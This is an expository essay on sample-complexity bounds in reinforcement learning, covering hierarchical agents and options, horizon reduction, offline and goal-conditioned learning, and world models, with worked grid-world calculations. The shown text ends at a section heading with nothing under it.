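*Sample Complexity of Goal-Conditioned Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Robert, Pike-Burke and Faisal, 2023) studies an agent with two levels. The high level sees part of the state, such as which room the agent is in, and chooses a subgoal, such as the north exit. The low level sees the rest of the state, such as the agent's position within the room, and has H_l steps to reach the subgoal. The high level chooses at most H_h subgoals per episode, so the horizon is H = H_h × H_l.

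Let S_h and S_l be the numbers of states that the two levels distinguish, and A_h the number of subgoals. Apart from constants and logarithms, the lower bound on the number of episodes is the larger of these two terms:

Low level: S_l A_h A H_l² / ε²

High level: S_h A_h H_h² / ε²

Each term is Dann and Brunskill's bound for a flat agent (one without subgoals), SAH²/ε², applied to one level. The low-level term contains A_h because the agent has to learn to reach every subgoal.

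Suppose walls divide the 100-by-100 grid into 100 identical rooms of 100 cells, each with 4 exits. An episode lasts 400 steps, which the agent splits into 20 subgoals of 20 steps each. A trip between opposite corners passes through 18 doors, so 20 subgoals are slightly more than it needs. The table leaves out the common factor 1/ε².

| Learner | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flat agent | 10,000 × 4 × 400² | 6.4 × 10⁹ |
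| Low level | 100 × 4 × 4 × 20² | 6.4 × 10⁵ |
| High level | 100 × 4 × 20² | 1.6 × 10⁵ |

The larger hierarchical term is 10,000 times smaller than the flat one. At a tolerance of 5 steps, it is 25,600 episodes instead of 256 million. Robert and colleagues recommend splitting the work as evenly as possible between the levels, since only the larger term counts, and using a small set of subgoals, because A_h appears in both terms.

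The calculation assumes that the agent already knows where the rooms and exits are and that all the rooms work alike. The best two-level policy can also be worse than the best flat one, because an agent that slips and lands next to a better exit must still walk to the exit it chose.

Even with these assumptions, comparing two lower bounds doesn't prove a saving, because the method with the smaller bound may still need more samples. Robert and colleagues say they don't know whether any algorithm can match their bound. The flat bound comes from the hardest MDPs with 10,000 states, in which every cell has its own unknown dynamics, unlike in a maze of identical rooms.

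The proof also has a gap. It shows that accuracy at both levels is enough to make the whole agent accurate, but a lower bound has to show that this accuracy is necessary. Examples in which only one level has anything left to learn could probably fill the gap.

### What happened in the experiments

In a two-level agent, the result of choosing "north exit" changes during training, because it depends on how well the low level can walk there. Robert and colleagues handle this with a hierarchical form of Q-learning that updates the high level only when the low level has reached its subgoal.

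They tested it on mazes of 4 to 1,024 rooms, where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and was otherwise random. With 4 or 16 identical rooms, it did little better than ordinary Q-learning, but in larger mazes it learned much faster. Mixing four room layouts hardly affected ordinary Q-learning but slowed the hierarchical agent somewhat, especially in small mazes, where it had more kinds of room to learn and met each kind less often. This fits the bound, in which the low-level term is larger until the maze has many rooms.

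They also tried Taxi, a standard problem where a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid picks up a passenger and delivers them. It has 404 reachable states, 6 actions and 200 steps per episode, so the flat formula gives 97 million, again without the 1/ε² factor. The agent needs only two subgoals, a pickup and a drop-off, from a list of eight. With 25 taxi positions and 100 steps per subgoal, the low-level term is 12 million and the high-level term is only 640. Robert and colleagues expected a small improvement because the two terms are so uneven, and the hierarchical agent did learn faster.

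In the mazes, though, the hierarchical agent used the same low-level table in every room with the same layout, while ordinary Q-learning had to learn separate entries for every cell. The results therefore don't separate the benefit of subgoals from the benefit of sharing the table. A flat learner with a shared model of the rooms would have been a useful third comparison.

### A formula with options

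Wibault and colleagues extend the analysis to many goals. Suppose the agent has Ω options, which are low-level behaviours that the high level can call as if each were one action, and that each option lasts n steps. Their formula for the number of samples is

SGΩ / ((1−γⁿ)³ε²) + SΩAn³ / ε²

where the first term is for the high level and the second for the low level. They obtain it by substituting options into the flat product formula, not by proving a new bound, so it inherits an unnecessary factor of G.

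With γ = 0.99 and options that last 10 steps each, the effective horizon at the high level is about 10 options instead of 100 steps. This reduces the cubic factor from a million to about 1,100.

Badly chosen options can more than cancel this gain. Wibault and colleagues consider the extreme case where the options must cover every sequence of n moves, so Ω = Aⁿ. The grid has about a million sequences of 10 moves, which would make the high-level term alone about 300 times as large as the flat formula. But if moves never failed, all those sequences would end in at most 121 cells, so an agent that describes its options by where they lead needs far fewer options.

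In another version of the formula, the agent merges situations that call for the same behaviour. This version replaces SG with C_h, the number of classes of state-goal pairs with the same best option, and SΩ with C_l, the number of classes of state-option pairs with the same best move. Merging can make the formula give almost any saving. Without options, the 100 million state-goal pairs in the grid fall into four classes, one for each best move, if one ignores ties. With four classes and four moves, the flat version of the merged formula gives 640,000 samples, or 16 tries per state-action pair.

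That can't be enough in general, because an agent that knew these classes would already know nearly the whole policy and would only have to learn which move goes with each class. The formula leaves out the samples needed to discover the classes, so it gives a reasonable estimate only when the agent knows the similarities in advance, as it does with identical rooms. Wibault and colleagues add that such classes suit policies but not value estimates, since the same move can be right in two cells at very different distances from the goal.

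### Do longer steps save data?

The cubic factor in the high-level term relies on the assumption that one high-level step can earn no more reward than one move. But an option that lasts 10 moves can earn 10 moves' worth of reward. With the grid's rewards shifted to lie between 0 and 1, values still range from 0 to 100, so the bound on the variance of the return is still 10,000.

The total-variance argument for a single goal gives a much higher number of tries than the horizon factor in the formula, which would allow only about 46. If the variance bound of 10,000 is split evenly over 10 options, each option can have a variance of 1,000, or a standard deviation of about 32. After N tries of each option in each state, the total error is about 10 × 32/√N, so the agent needs about 4,000 tries to reduce it to 5 steps. A flat learner needs 40,000 tries of each move. Using options therefore reduces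 the number of high-level samples by a factor of n = 10, but each sample takes 10 moves to collect, so the agent still makes about 40,000 moves per state-option pair.

In general, the high level needs about

1 / (n(1−γ)³ε²)

tries per state-option pair when n is well below the effective horizon, and multiplying by n steps per try gives back the flat rate. This calculation is a heuristic and not a theorem, and neither Robert and colleagues nor Wibault and colleagues make it. But it agrees with *Is Long Horizon RL More Difficult Than Short Horizon RL?*, where the total reward has a fixed range and the horizon adds only logarithms to the number of episodes. In that setting, shortening the horizon has very little left to save.

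Rescaling the rewards doesn't help either. The algorithm in *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* rescales them so that a full-length option counts as much as a single move. A tolerance of 5 steps is then only about half an option, and putting this smaller ε into the formula brings the number back to about 4,000 tries. The algorithm's high level also discounts by 0.99 per option rather than per move, so its horizon covers more moves but no fewer decisions.

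The same correction changes the comparison for the maze of rooms. A high-level step there can earn up to 20 steps' reward, which multiplies the high-level term by 20² = 400. Low-level errors also add up over 20 subgoals, so each walk must be 20 times as accurate. That takes 400 times as many walks, but each episode contains 20, so the low-level term grows by a factor of 20. Robert and colleagues derive this factor in their proof and then drop it, which is valid for a lower bound but makes the hierarchy look better in the comparison. The next table shows the corrected terms for different amounts of merging, again without 1/ε².

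| Situations the agent treats as the same | High level | Low level | Saving over the flat agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.4 × 10⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | None |
| All cells in a room, when choosing an exit | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁹ | 5 times |
| Also matching cells in different rooms, when walking | 6.4 × 10⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁷ | 100 times |

The apparent saving of 10,000 has shrunk to 100, and without merging there is none. The low-level terms still contain a factor of 4 for the exits. Since moves have the same results whichever exit the agent is heading for, this factor should shrink to a logarithm, which would raise the saving in the middle row to about 20. But the time to reach an exit may depend on which door the agent entered by. If the high-level state has to include that door, there are 400 high-level states instead of 100, and the largest saving falls from 100 to 25.

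A flat planner can get the same hundredfold saving if the rooms are known to be identical. It then has 400 sets of transition probabilities to estimate instead of 40,000, so SAH² falls to 6.4 × 10⁷. By this calculation, the saving in data comes from that knowledge and doesn't depend on subgoals. Subgoals may still make exploration easier, since the agent gets a signal after 20 steps instead of 400.

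### Why shorter horizons help neural networks

Experiments with neural networks seem to contradict this, because shortening the horizon often helps a lot. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) trained goal-reaching agents on fixed datasets of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion transitions. The tasks were to rearrange eight cubes with a robot arm, solve one puzzle with 20 buttons and another with 24, and steer a simulated humanoid through a giant maze.

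None of the four standard flat methods solved all the tasks, even with a billion transitions, and all four failed completely with eight cubes. Their success rates often levelled off far below 100% as the datasets grew. The same methods did well with two cubes or 16 buttons, on data from the same scripts, so poor data coverage is an unlikely explanation. Networks up to 35 times as large, with up to 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but didn't solve the problem. Longer training and larger batches helped in the humanoid maze but not on the other three tasks.

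Park and colleagues then isolated the effect of the horizon with a lock, a row of 256 to 4,096 states with two actions in each. One action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. They trained two versions of DQN, a neural-network form of Q-learning, on data that covered the whole lock. One version updated each value estimate from the estimate one step ahead. The other used the sum of 64 observed rewards and the estimate 64 steps ahead, so values passed back from the goal through 64 times fewer updates.

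The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew. Its estimates were about as consistent with their neighbours as the 64-step version's, but much farther from the true values, and the error increased with distance from the goal. Small errors had built up from one estimate to the next. Lower learning rates and larger networks helped little or not at all.

The one-step learner had enough data to solve even the longest lock perfectly, but it failed to turn that data into accurate values. That lock has 8,192 state-action pairs, and each always has the same result, so a planner could solve it after trying each pair once. Plain Q-learning has a related weakness even with a table, because errors spread backward and increase the number of samples it needs by an extra factor of the horizon. Longer steps can remove this kind of inefficiency without reducing the number of samples that the best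 possible learner needs.

On the robot tasks, Park and colleagues made the same change to one of the flat methods, using returns over 25 or 50 steps without changing the network. This raised its success rate on many tasks. Splitting the policy into two levels helped on different tasks, and some of these, including the one with eight cubes, seemed to require the split.

Their own method, SHARSA, does both. It learns from the data to propose subgoals 25 or 50 steps ahead. It draws 32 proposals, picks the one with the highest estimated value and imitates the moves that led to such subgoals in the data. Only SHARSA and a variant of it achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks. No method mastered all four, even with a billion transitions, and more data sometimes made SHARSA worse. SHARSA also relies on the recorded behaviour being nearly optimal over short stretches, because it treats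 the rewards along each stretch as those a good agent would receive.

*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem in language-model agents. Its tasks use the same decision rules and differ only in how many actions they require. Increasing the length alone made training severely unstable, partly because it was hard to determine which actions had earned the reward. Shortening the horizon helped here too.

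### Testing reuse

Wibault and colleagues tried to make agents reuse experience from similar places. They started from HIQL, an earlier two-level method that learns its options from value estimates. HIQL can give two situations the same option because they are equally far from their subgoals, even if they require opposite moves. Their method, ARLi, instead learns the options together with the low-level policy, so that situations requiring similar moves get similar options. A second version, ARLe, also describes each subgoal by its displacement from the agent when estimating low-level values, so "two metres ahead" means the same thing everywhere in a maze.

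The table gives success rates in percent, with 95% confidence intervals from four training runs. The "short trips" datasets contain only short journeys, which the agent has to join together. The hierarchical baseline in each row is the best of three versions of HIQL.

| Maze and data | Flat baseline | Best hierarchical baseline | ARLi | ARLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, long trips | 0 ± 0 | 55 ± 11 | 48 ± 8 | 16 ± 2 |
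| Point, short trips | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 | 0 ± 0 |
| Ant, long trips | 0 ± 0 | 48 ± 6 | 48 ± 3 | 42 ± 4 |
| Ant, short trips | 0 ± 0 | 20 ± 3 | 32 ± 7 | 21 ± 1 |
| Ant with teleporters, short trips | 49 ± 2 | 43 ± 3 | 36 ± 5 | 41 ± 4 |
| Humanoid, long trips | 1 ± 1 | 22 ± 11 | 49 ± 6 | 38 ± 4 |
| Humanoid, short trips | 0 ± 0 | 4 ± 3 | 13 ± 2 | 10 ± 3 |

ARLi is clearly ahead in three of the seven rows, including both humanoid mazes. It roughly ties with the best version of HIQL for the point and the ant on long trips, and no method succeeds with the point on short trips. Reuse plausibly matters more for a humanoid, which has to coordinate many joints in the same way in every corridor, than for a point with only two coordinates. Across all 15 of the paper's environments, ARLi's advantage tended to grow with the ratio of state dimensions to dataset size, but the trend was weak and not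 statistically significant.

The flat method performs better when there are teleporters. The high level learns its values without using actions, so it can treat a lucky teleport as something the agent can choose to do. Hindsight replay has a similar bias when outcomes are random. Another weakness of ARLe is that a subgoal behind a wall has the same displacement as one across open floor.

*Q-Shaped Options* gives a clearer account of what options should keep and discard. An option should describe the outcome of a stretch of behaviour, not the exact moves. Two subgoals may share an option in a given state only if the same moves are best for both, and options should ignore differences that don't affect which moves are best. The method learns its options through the Q-functions of both levels. The authors prove that if the low-level Q-function is exact, the options keep every distinction needed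 to choose the best moves, but they have no guarantee that the options will discard the unnecessary ones.

The paper also compares its learned options with a baseline that trains its policies in the same way and uses subgoals equally far ahead, but describes each subgoal by its complete state. This comparison largely isolates the effect of reuse. Over 11 environments, the learned options averaged 54% success (95% interval 51 to 56) and the baseline averaged 47% (46 to 48). In the humanoid maze, the learned options raised success from 44% to 90%. They made no difference in the giant ant maze, where both methods reached 68%, and with teleporters they lowered success from 66% to 54%.

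The best competing method overall, the variant of SHARSA, averaged 49%. In the humanoid maze, the closest competing method was OPAL, which reached 82% even though its options encode exact sequences of moves and so don't meet the first requirement. On the smallest button puzzle, a flat method succeeded every time, while the learned options succeeded 72% of the time. Abstraction can therefore discard useful information, and its value depends heavily on the task.

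Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, study reuse across different distances to the goal rather than between similar places. They want a policy trained only on nearby goals, which are easier to learn, to reach distant ones too.

The sample formula assumes that the high level acts once every n steps, but these two-level agents don't commit to their options that way. The agent in *Q-Shaped Options* chooses a new option at every step. When it had to keep each option for 13 steps, about half of an option's length of 25, its success rate fell from 68% to 54% in the giant ant maze and from 70% to 14% on a task with two cubes.

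## What replaces the state count when states cannot be listed?

If a robot's surroundings have 50 on-off variables, such as doors, lights and switches, there are 2⁵⁰ possible states, or about 10¹⁵. With four actions, trying each action once in every state would take about 4.5 × 10¹⁵ samples. There are about 10²¹²⁴ possible black-and-white images of 84 by 84 pixels, so any bound proportional to the number of states S is useless when each image is a state.

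When states cannot be listed, theorists limit the learner to a class of models, value functions or policies. In the best cases, the logarithm of the size of the class replaces the number of states, S, in the sample complexity bound. But even with a small class of policies, the number of samples can still grow exponentially with the horizon.

### Counting functions instead of states

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) starts from ordinary classification. Suppose a learner has a million programs for recognizing cats and tests them all on the same labelled photographs. By the union bound, about 88,000 photographs are enough to estimate every program's error rate to within one percentage point with 95% probability, no matter how many photographs could exist.

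The same measure applies to tables. Rounding the grid's Q-values for one goal to whole steps gives each of the 40,000 entries 101 possible values. The natural logarithm of the number of possible tables is then about 185,000, which is proportional to SA. A learner that can rule out most tables in advance has a smaller class and may need less data.

With 10,000 goals and an unrelated table for each, the logarithm of the class size is 10,000 times as large, which resembles the product formula. If the learner instead relabels its data and fits each goal's table separately, only the logarithm of the number of goals matters, as in the bound for GOALIVE, and this adds 9.2 to the 185,000. A class of models doesn't grow with the number of goals.

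How the agent represents the goal also affects the size of the policy class. In an open, uniform 100-by-100 grid, the best move depends only on the displacement from the agent to the goal, apart from effects at the edges. There are 39,601 displacements but 100 million state-goal pairs. *DAGR* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that for tasks like this, encoding the state and goal separately gives a larger upper bound on the complexity of the policy class than using their difference directly. The paper notes that this doesn't prove the class itself is more complex. Its method improved navigation, but most of the gain came from a part of the network other than the one that compares state and goal.

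### Many goals with a linear model

*Adaptive Multi-Goal Exploration* gives a bound of this kind for many goals. It assumes a linear mixture MDP, in which the transition probabilities have the form

P(s′ | s, a) = θ₁φ₁(s′ | s, a) + … + θ_dφ_d(s′ | s, a)

The agent knows the functions φ and has to learn only the d weights θ. In the grid, each cell might have one of ten known floor types, and the chance of a slip might depend only on that type. With ten types and five possible results per move, there are 50 weights. The agent can then use a slip on ice in one corner to improve its estimate of the chance of slipping on ice anywhere in the grid.

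The agent can't keep a separate count for each state, so it fits the weights θ by regression. For any table of values, the average next value is linear in θ, and the agent compares this prediction with the value of the state it reached. A second regression estimates how large the errors in the agent's distance estimates may be, which AdaGoal needs to choose the next goal.

With probability at least 1−δ, this version of AdaGoal learns to reach every goal within L steps of the start, to within ε, after

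Õ(L⁴d²/ε²) exploration steps

for ε up to 1. The Õ hides a factor of log G, and S doesn't appear. For the grid with 50 weights, L = 100 and a tolerance of 5, the formula gives 10 billion steps. AdaGoal's bound for tables gives about 80 trillion, nearly all of it from the second term.

The bound is worse than the one for tables if the features are poorly chosen. If every state-action pair has its own five weights, d is 200,000 and the formula gives 1.6 × 10¹⁷ steps. The bound also has one more factor of L than the main term for tables, though the authors expect a tighter analysis to improve it.

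The theorem still assumes a finite number of states and treats each goal as a single state. With 50 on-off variables and every state as a goal, log G is only about 35, but the algorithm's computation grows in proportion to G, and it would have to maintain estimates for about 10¹⁵ goals. The agent also needs a reset and must be able to sum over all possible next states.

Single states can also be poor goals in such a world. If 40 of the 50 variables change at random on every step, reaching one exact state takes about a trillion steps on average, even if the agent controls the other ten perfectly. Practically no states are within L steps of the start, so the guarantee applies to almost none. A person would more naturally ask for "door 3 open", but that is a set of states, which the theorem doesn't cover.

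### When the class contains the right values

The obvious requirement for a class of value functions is realizability, which means that the class contains the correct function. With realizability alone, a standard reinforcement learning method can fail even with infinite data, whereas a classification learner with enough data can find a function that does about as well as the correct one.

Jiang and Xie trace this to an example that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published in 1996. A simple version has two states, both of which lead to the second state, and no rewards. The class gives the first state the value θ and the second 2θ. The correct values are both 0, so the class contains them at θ = 0. In each round, the learner refits θ to the discounted values of the next states. If the data contain both states equally often, the best fit multiplies θ by 6γ/5. With γ = 0.99 and a starting value of 1,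 θ reaches about 5,500 after 50 rounds.

The exact update in each round gives a function outside the class. If θ is 1, the update gives both states the value 1.98, but every function in the class makes the second value twice the first. Bellman completeness rules this out by requiring that the exact update of any function in the class also be in the class. It holds for linear functions if the transition probabilities are linear in known features. Enlarging the class can break completeness, because the updates of the added functions must also be in the class. A bigger neural network may therefore satisfy the condition less well than a smaller one.

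### Why a small policy class can still be expensive

A learner could avoid value functions and search a class of policies directly. Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025), in *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, give a baseline for how many samples this takes without further assumptions. Up to other factors, it is the smallest of

A^H, SA and |Π|

where |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The learner can try random sequences of actions, learn a table, or test each policy separately. None of these costs is logarithmic in the size of the class.

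The lower bounds use a combination lock. The agent has two actions at each step, and one wrong choice puts it on a bad track that earns nothing. A learner with a table could solve an ordinary lock quickly, because it would recognize the good state at each step and try the other action there. In this lock, every state shows a picture drawn from an enormous set, so the agent almost never sees the same picture twice and can't tell which track it is on. With 100 steps, there are about 10³⁰ action sequences to try, although the natural logarithm of that number is only 69.

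Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that the number of samples is still exponential in H even with a simulator that accepts any state and action. Pictures from the bad track vastly outnumber those from the good one, so a learner that queries pictures at random almost always gets a bad one. The result holds even though the class is policy complete, which means that for any policy in it and any step, it also contains a policy that takes the action that is best at that step if the agent follows the original policy afterwards.

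A suitable class of value functions would make the problem tractable. Krishnamurthy and colleagues cite an earlier algorithm that can restart from any state it has already seen and needs a number of samples polynomial in H and log |F|, where |F| is the number of functions in the class and the class contains Q⋆. The bound also depends on how widely the policies' visits are spread. In the lock, log |F| is exponential in H, because a value function must encode which pictures belong to the good track. The small policy class leaves out this information, and the learner would need many samples to find it.

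### What good starting points can do

If the main obstacle is reaching the right states, it might help to start some episodes there. In the μ-reset setting, the agent can begin an episode at the usual start or in a state drawn from a given distribution μ. If μ has good coverage and the policy class is policy-complete, the PSDP algorithm needs only polynomially many samples. PSDP learns a policy one step at a time, working backward from the last step.

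Krishnamurthy and colleagues showed that the number of samples can be exponential in H if the policy class might not contain the best policy. They left open the case where the class contains the best policy but isn't policy complete. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with μ-Resets* (Li, 2026) settled that case, with results Li obtained using GPT-5.6 Pro. The answer depends on how one measures the coverage of μ.

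The weaker condition bounds the ratio between how often any policy visits a state and how often episodes start there under μ. Even if this ratio is never above 4, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with H. The stronger condition, pushforward concentrability, bounds the ratio between the probability that any single action leads to a state and that state's probability under μ. Li proved that if this ratio is bounded and the number of actions is fixed, the number of episodes needed is exponential in √H, with matching upper and lower bounds of this form.

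The square root comes from learning several steps at once. Suppose H = 100, there are two actions, and the pushforward ratio is 8. PSDP's error can grow eightfold at each step, for a total factor of 8⁹⁹. Li's algorithm divides the episode into ten blocks of ten steps. It tries random action sequences within each block, which multiplies the number of episodes by 2¹⁰, but the error grows only at the nine boundaries between blocks. The number of episodes depends on the square of that growth, so the two factors multiply to 2¹⁰ × 8¹⁸, or about 2 × 10¹⁹. The lower bound's exponential factor would be only about 1,000 if the unspecified constant in its exponent were 1. The theorems therefore give little indication of how many episodes a 100-step task actually needs.

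### How well a dataset covers the best policy

For an offline learner, the usual measure of coverage is the concentrability coefficient, which compares the data with the states and actions that a policy visits:

C = the largest value of d^π(s, a) / μ(s, a)

Here d^π(s, a) is the share of discounted time that policy π spends on the state-action pair (s, a), and μ(s, a) is now that pair's share of the dataset. If a policy spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.01% of the data, C is at least 100. If the pair is missing from the data, C is infinite.

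With a Bellman-complete class and enough coverage, Jiang and Xie's bound on the number of recorded transitions is about

C log(|F||Π|/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

when rewards lie between 0 and 1. With a million value functions, a million policies and the grid's usual tolerance, this is about 120 million times C. The number of states matters only through C.

A simple learner that picks the policy with the highest estimated value needs good coverage of every policy it considers, since a poorly covered policy may get a high estimate by chance. This is impossible in a branching tree with four moves at each of 100 steps, where each path is a policy and no dataset can cover all 4¹⁰⁰ of them well. A pessimistic learner instead computes the lowest plausible value of each policy given the data and picks the policy where this value is highest. C then has to be small only for the policy that the learner is meant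 to match.

According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, a learner with good features but poor coverage becomes too cautious. If the features are wrong, the learner fits the wrong function with high confidence even when coverage is good, and more data won't correct this.

A small function class and data that cover the best policy well are not always enough for sample-efficient offline learning. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (Liu, Snyder and Wei, 2026) constructs an example with a class of only four candidate functions that contains Q⋆ and is Bellman complete. The agent's first action leads to one of many rooms in group A or group B. Rooms in group B lead to a state where the best final action can be learned from the data, while rooms in group A lead to a state where the agent has to guess between two actions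 that never appear in the data.

The learner has to find out which first action leads to group B, but its records are separate transitions. Some show which room an action led to, and others show where a room leads. The learner can connect them only if the same room appears in both kinds of record, which takes about √S records, or about 34 million with 2⁵⁰ states. It could also compare the two actions' immediate rewards, but these may be almost equal. Complete trajectories would solve this short example, though Liu and colleagues prove a similar bound for trajectories in a longer one. They also show that learning becomes feasible under further conditions, such as when the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin.

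For linear value functions, much depends on the form of the data. *A Tutorial* (2025) describes a lower bound of (d/2)^H samples, even when the data cover all d feature directions. With 50 features and 100 steps, this is about 10¹⁴⁰. But *Computationally Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with All-Policy Linear Realizability* (2026) gives an upper bound of about

CH³d(B² + H²d)/ε² trajectories

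where B limits the size of the linear coefficients and C measures coverage of the features. It requires known features that represent the values of every policy, at least approximately, and complete trajectories from a single behaviour policy. The complete trajectories seem to be what removes the exponential.

### When every goal has its own best policy

With many goals, the dataset has to cover the best policy for each one. In the grid, excluding time at the goal, the best route from a fixed start to one goal spends at most 1% of its discounted time on any one pair if it never revisits a cell. Recorded trips along that route give C = 1. The same trips are useless for a goal in the opposite direction, where C is infinite.

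A dataset that contains all 40,000 pairs equally often gives C of at most 400 for every goal at once. So in this example, with the best choice of data in each case, going from one goal to 10,000 multiplies C by at most 400. More goals require more samples because the data need wider coverage, but once coverage is wide enough, further goals add little to the number of samples needed.

Zhu and Zhang (2023), in *Provably Efficient Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, define the coefficient separately for each combination of state, action and goal, as do Wibault and colleagues and *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. This can make the data look worse than they are. Suppose all the recorded trips to one shelf took a detour, while trips to the next shelf went straight down the corridor. For the first shelf, the corridor moves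 never appear under its own label, so C is infinite. If the learner relabels the data, it can use the corridor moves for both shelves. (Merging similar state-goal pairs can lower C in a similar way.)

### What theorists have proved for offline goals

Zhu and Zhang proved a bound for a modified version of GoFAR, an existing offline method. The algorithm first learns a value function, with a penalty of weight α for departing from the data. It then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that did better than expected. Both steps are forms of regression, so the algorithm avoids the unstable minimax optimization that many other methods with guarantees rely on.

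The proof assumes that the data cover the best policy under the penalty, that the classes contain this policy and its value function, and that every policy in the class gives each action at least some small probability. If outcomes are random, the learner also needs a class of models that contains the true dynamics. Bellman completeness isn't necessary. With N records, the loss is at most about

C / N^(1/12)

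apart from factors for the range of the values, the sizes of the classes and the smallest action probability. The number of records therefore grows as 1/ε¹². Halving the loss takes 4,096 times as much data, and so does compensating for a doubling of C. The grid's tolerance is 0.05 on Zhu and Zhang's scale, which already gives 4 × 10¹⁵ records with C = 1 and the other factors left out.

Zhu and Zhang note that their analysis applies equally to a single task, so the goals aren't the reason for this slow rate. They compare the rate with the N^(−1/6) of Zhan and colleagues and the optimal N^(−1/2) of Rashidinejad and colleagues, both from 2022. Those two methods require two-sided optimization, and the faster one also assumes a form of completeness and a known behaviour policy.

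The guarantee is also only for the average over goals, so an agent that meets it may still fail completely on some of them.

Zhu and Zhang also varied α on five simulated robot tasks. The original method uses α = 1, which in theory can leave a loss that no amount of data removes. The best values were between 0.05 and 0.5, but most of the differences were small compared with the variation among the three training runs. The experiments support tuning α, but they don't test how the loss depends on the amount of data.

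*How to Solve Contextual Goal-Oriented Problems with Offline Datasets?* allows a goal to be a set of states. In this 2024 paper, the learner has a dataset of transitions and a separate dataset of example states that satisfy a goal. It doesn't need the examples of failure that an earlier method required. The paper proves that a pessimistic learner can use the two datasets to learn to reach the goal set, provided that the transitions cover some policy that reaches it.

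## What do the bounds imply about the cost of general-purpose agents?

A general-purpose agent has to handle far more goals than anyone could list, but this alone needn't require much more data. An agent that has learned the dynamics accurately can plan for any goal it understands, so extra goals mainly add computing time. However, the bounds don't reliably predict how much experience such an agent needs in practice, because they describe a learner with no prior knowledge in the hardest environment of a given size.

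### Errands with several stops

Suppose the agent in the grid has to visit k cells in a given order. There are 10,000^k such errands. For ten stops that is 10⁴⁰, but its natural logarithm is only 92, so the union bound gives about 7.8 times as many samples as for one goal, before allowing for the longer trip. The logarithm wouldn't reach S, the number of states, until the errands had about 1,100 stops.

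The agent doesn't need even this increase. When it arrives at the first stop it is always in the same cell, so the way it got there has no effect on the rest of the trip. The best plan is to follow the best policy for the first cell, then the best policy for the second, and so on. An agent that can reach every cell from every other can already run all 10⁴⁰ errands. (A deadline for the whole errand would change this, because an agent that is running late may want to take more risks.)

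The longer horizon can still require many more samples. Losses on the ten legs add up, so an agent that wastes 5 steps per leg wastes 50 on the errand. To waste only 5 in all, it has to be ten times as accurate on each leg, which takes 100 times as many samples. Applying the general formula to the errand as a single trip with ten times the horizon gives a higher estimate of 1,000 times as many.

Chaining policies no longer works when a stop can be any of several places. If a robot has to fetch a box from any shelf that holds one and then take it to the packing table, going to the nearest shelf may leave it far from the table. The agent then needs accurate values for combinations of sets. The logarithm of the number of goals is 6,931 for one set of cells and 13,863 for two. The second figure is larger than S, so a bound that grows with the logarithm no longer helps, because S times as many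 samples as for one goal are enough for every possible reward function.

The number of goals grows even faster when goals can be either-or. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, notes that it grows doubly exponentially with the length of the sequences. The grid has 100 million two-stop errands, and a goal could accept any subset of them, so the natural logarithm of the number of goals is about 69 million.

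The agent doesn't need a union bound, which is useless over that many goals. If the errors in its estimated next-state probabilities add up to at most 0.001 for each state and action, its estimate of the chance of any event within 100 steps is off by at most 0.05. This covers every goal the agent can complete in that time, even if the goal wasn't known in advance.

### Recovering the dynamics from a policy

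Accurate dynamics are enough for a huge range of goals. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a kind of converse. If an agent does well enough on a wide range of multi-step goals, one can work out the dynamics from its policy alone. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent sees the current state, the dynamics never change, and every state is reachable from every other.
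- The policy is deterministic, though it may depend on everything that has happened so far.
- A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "be in this state next" or "eventually take this action in that state", or an either-or choice between sequences. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence.
- For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−f times the best possible chance.

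(The paper calls the failure rate δ, but it has nothing to do with the δ in a PAC guarantee.) The policy then determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−f)) )

The proof gets the estimate from the agent's choices between two bets. Suppose moving north from some cell works 80% of the time. The agent is given a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can take action 1 now and then have at most k successes in 100 tries of that move, or take action 2 now and then have more than k. When k is 60, a good agent takes action 2 because more than 60 successes are almost certain, but when k is 90 it takes action 1. It switches near k = 80, which gives an estimate of 0.8. An imperfect agent may choose the less likely bet, but only if that bet's chance of success is at least 1−f times the other's.

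For this move, with n = 101 and f = 0.1, the estimate is within 0.06 of the true probability. If the agent succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one, the error can be as large as 0.18, but this limit falls to 0.018 if the agent's goals have a depth of 10,001. For a rare event, such as a slip with a probability of one in a thousand, the error can be as large as 0.0047 with n = 101 and f = 0.1. That is nearly five times the probability itself, so the agent may have learned nothing about the slip.

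The theorem depends on these odd goals, and ordinary navigation may reveal much less. If every move in an open grid fails with the same probability q and leaves the agent where it is, the shortest route is best whatever q is. An agent could therefore have a perfect policy for all 10,000 cells that contains no information about q. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent whose goals concern only the very next state needn't have learned the transition probabilities at all. For example, if all actions in a state have the same effect, every choice there is optimal whatever that effect is.

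### What the theorem adds to the sample bounds

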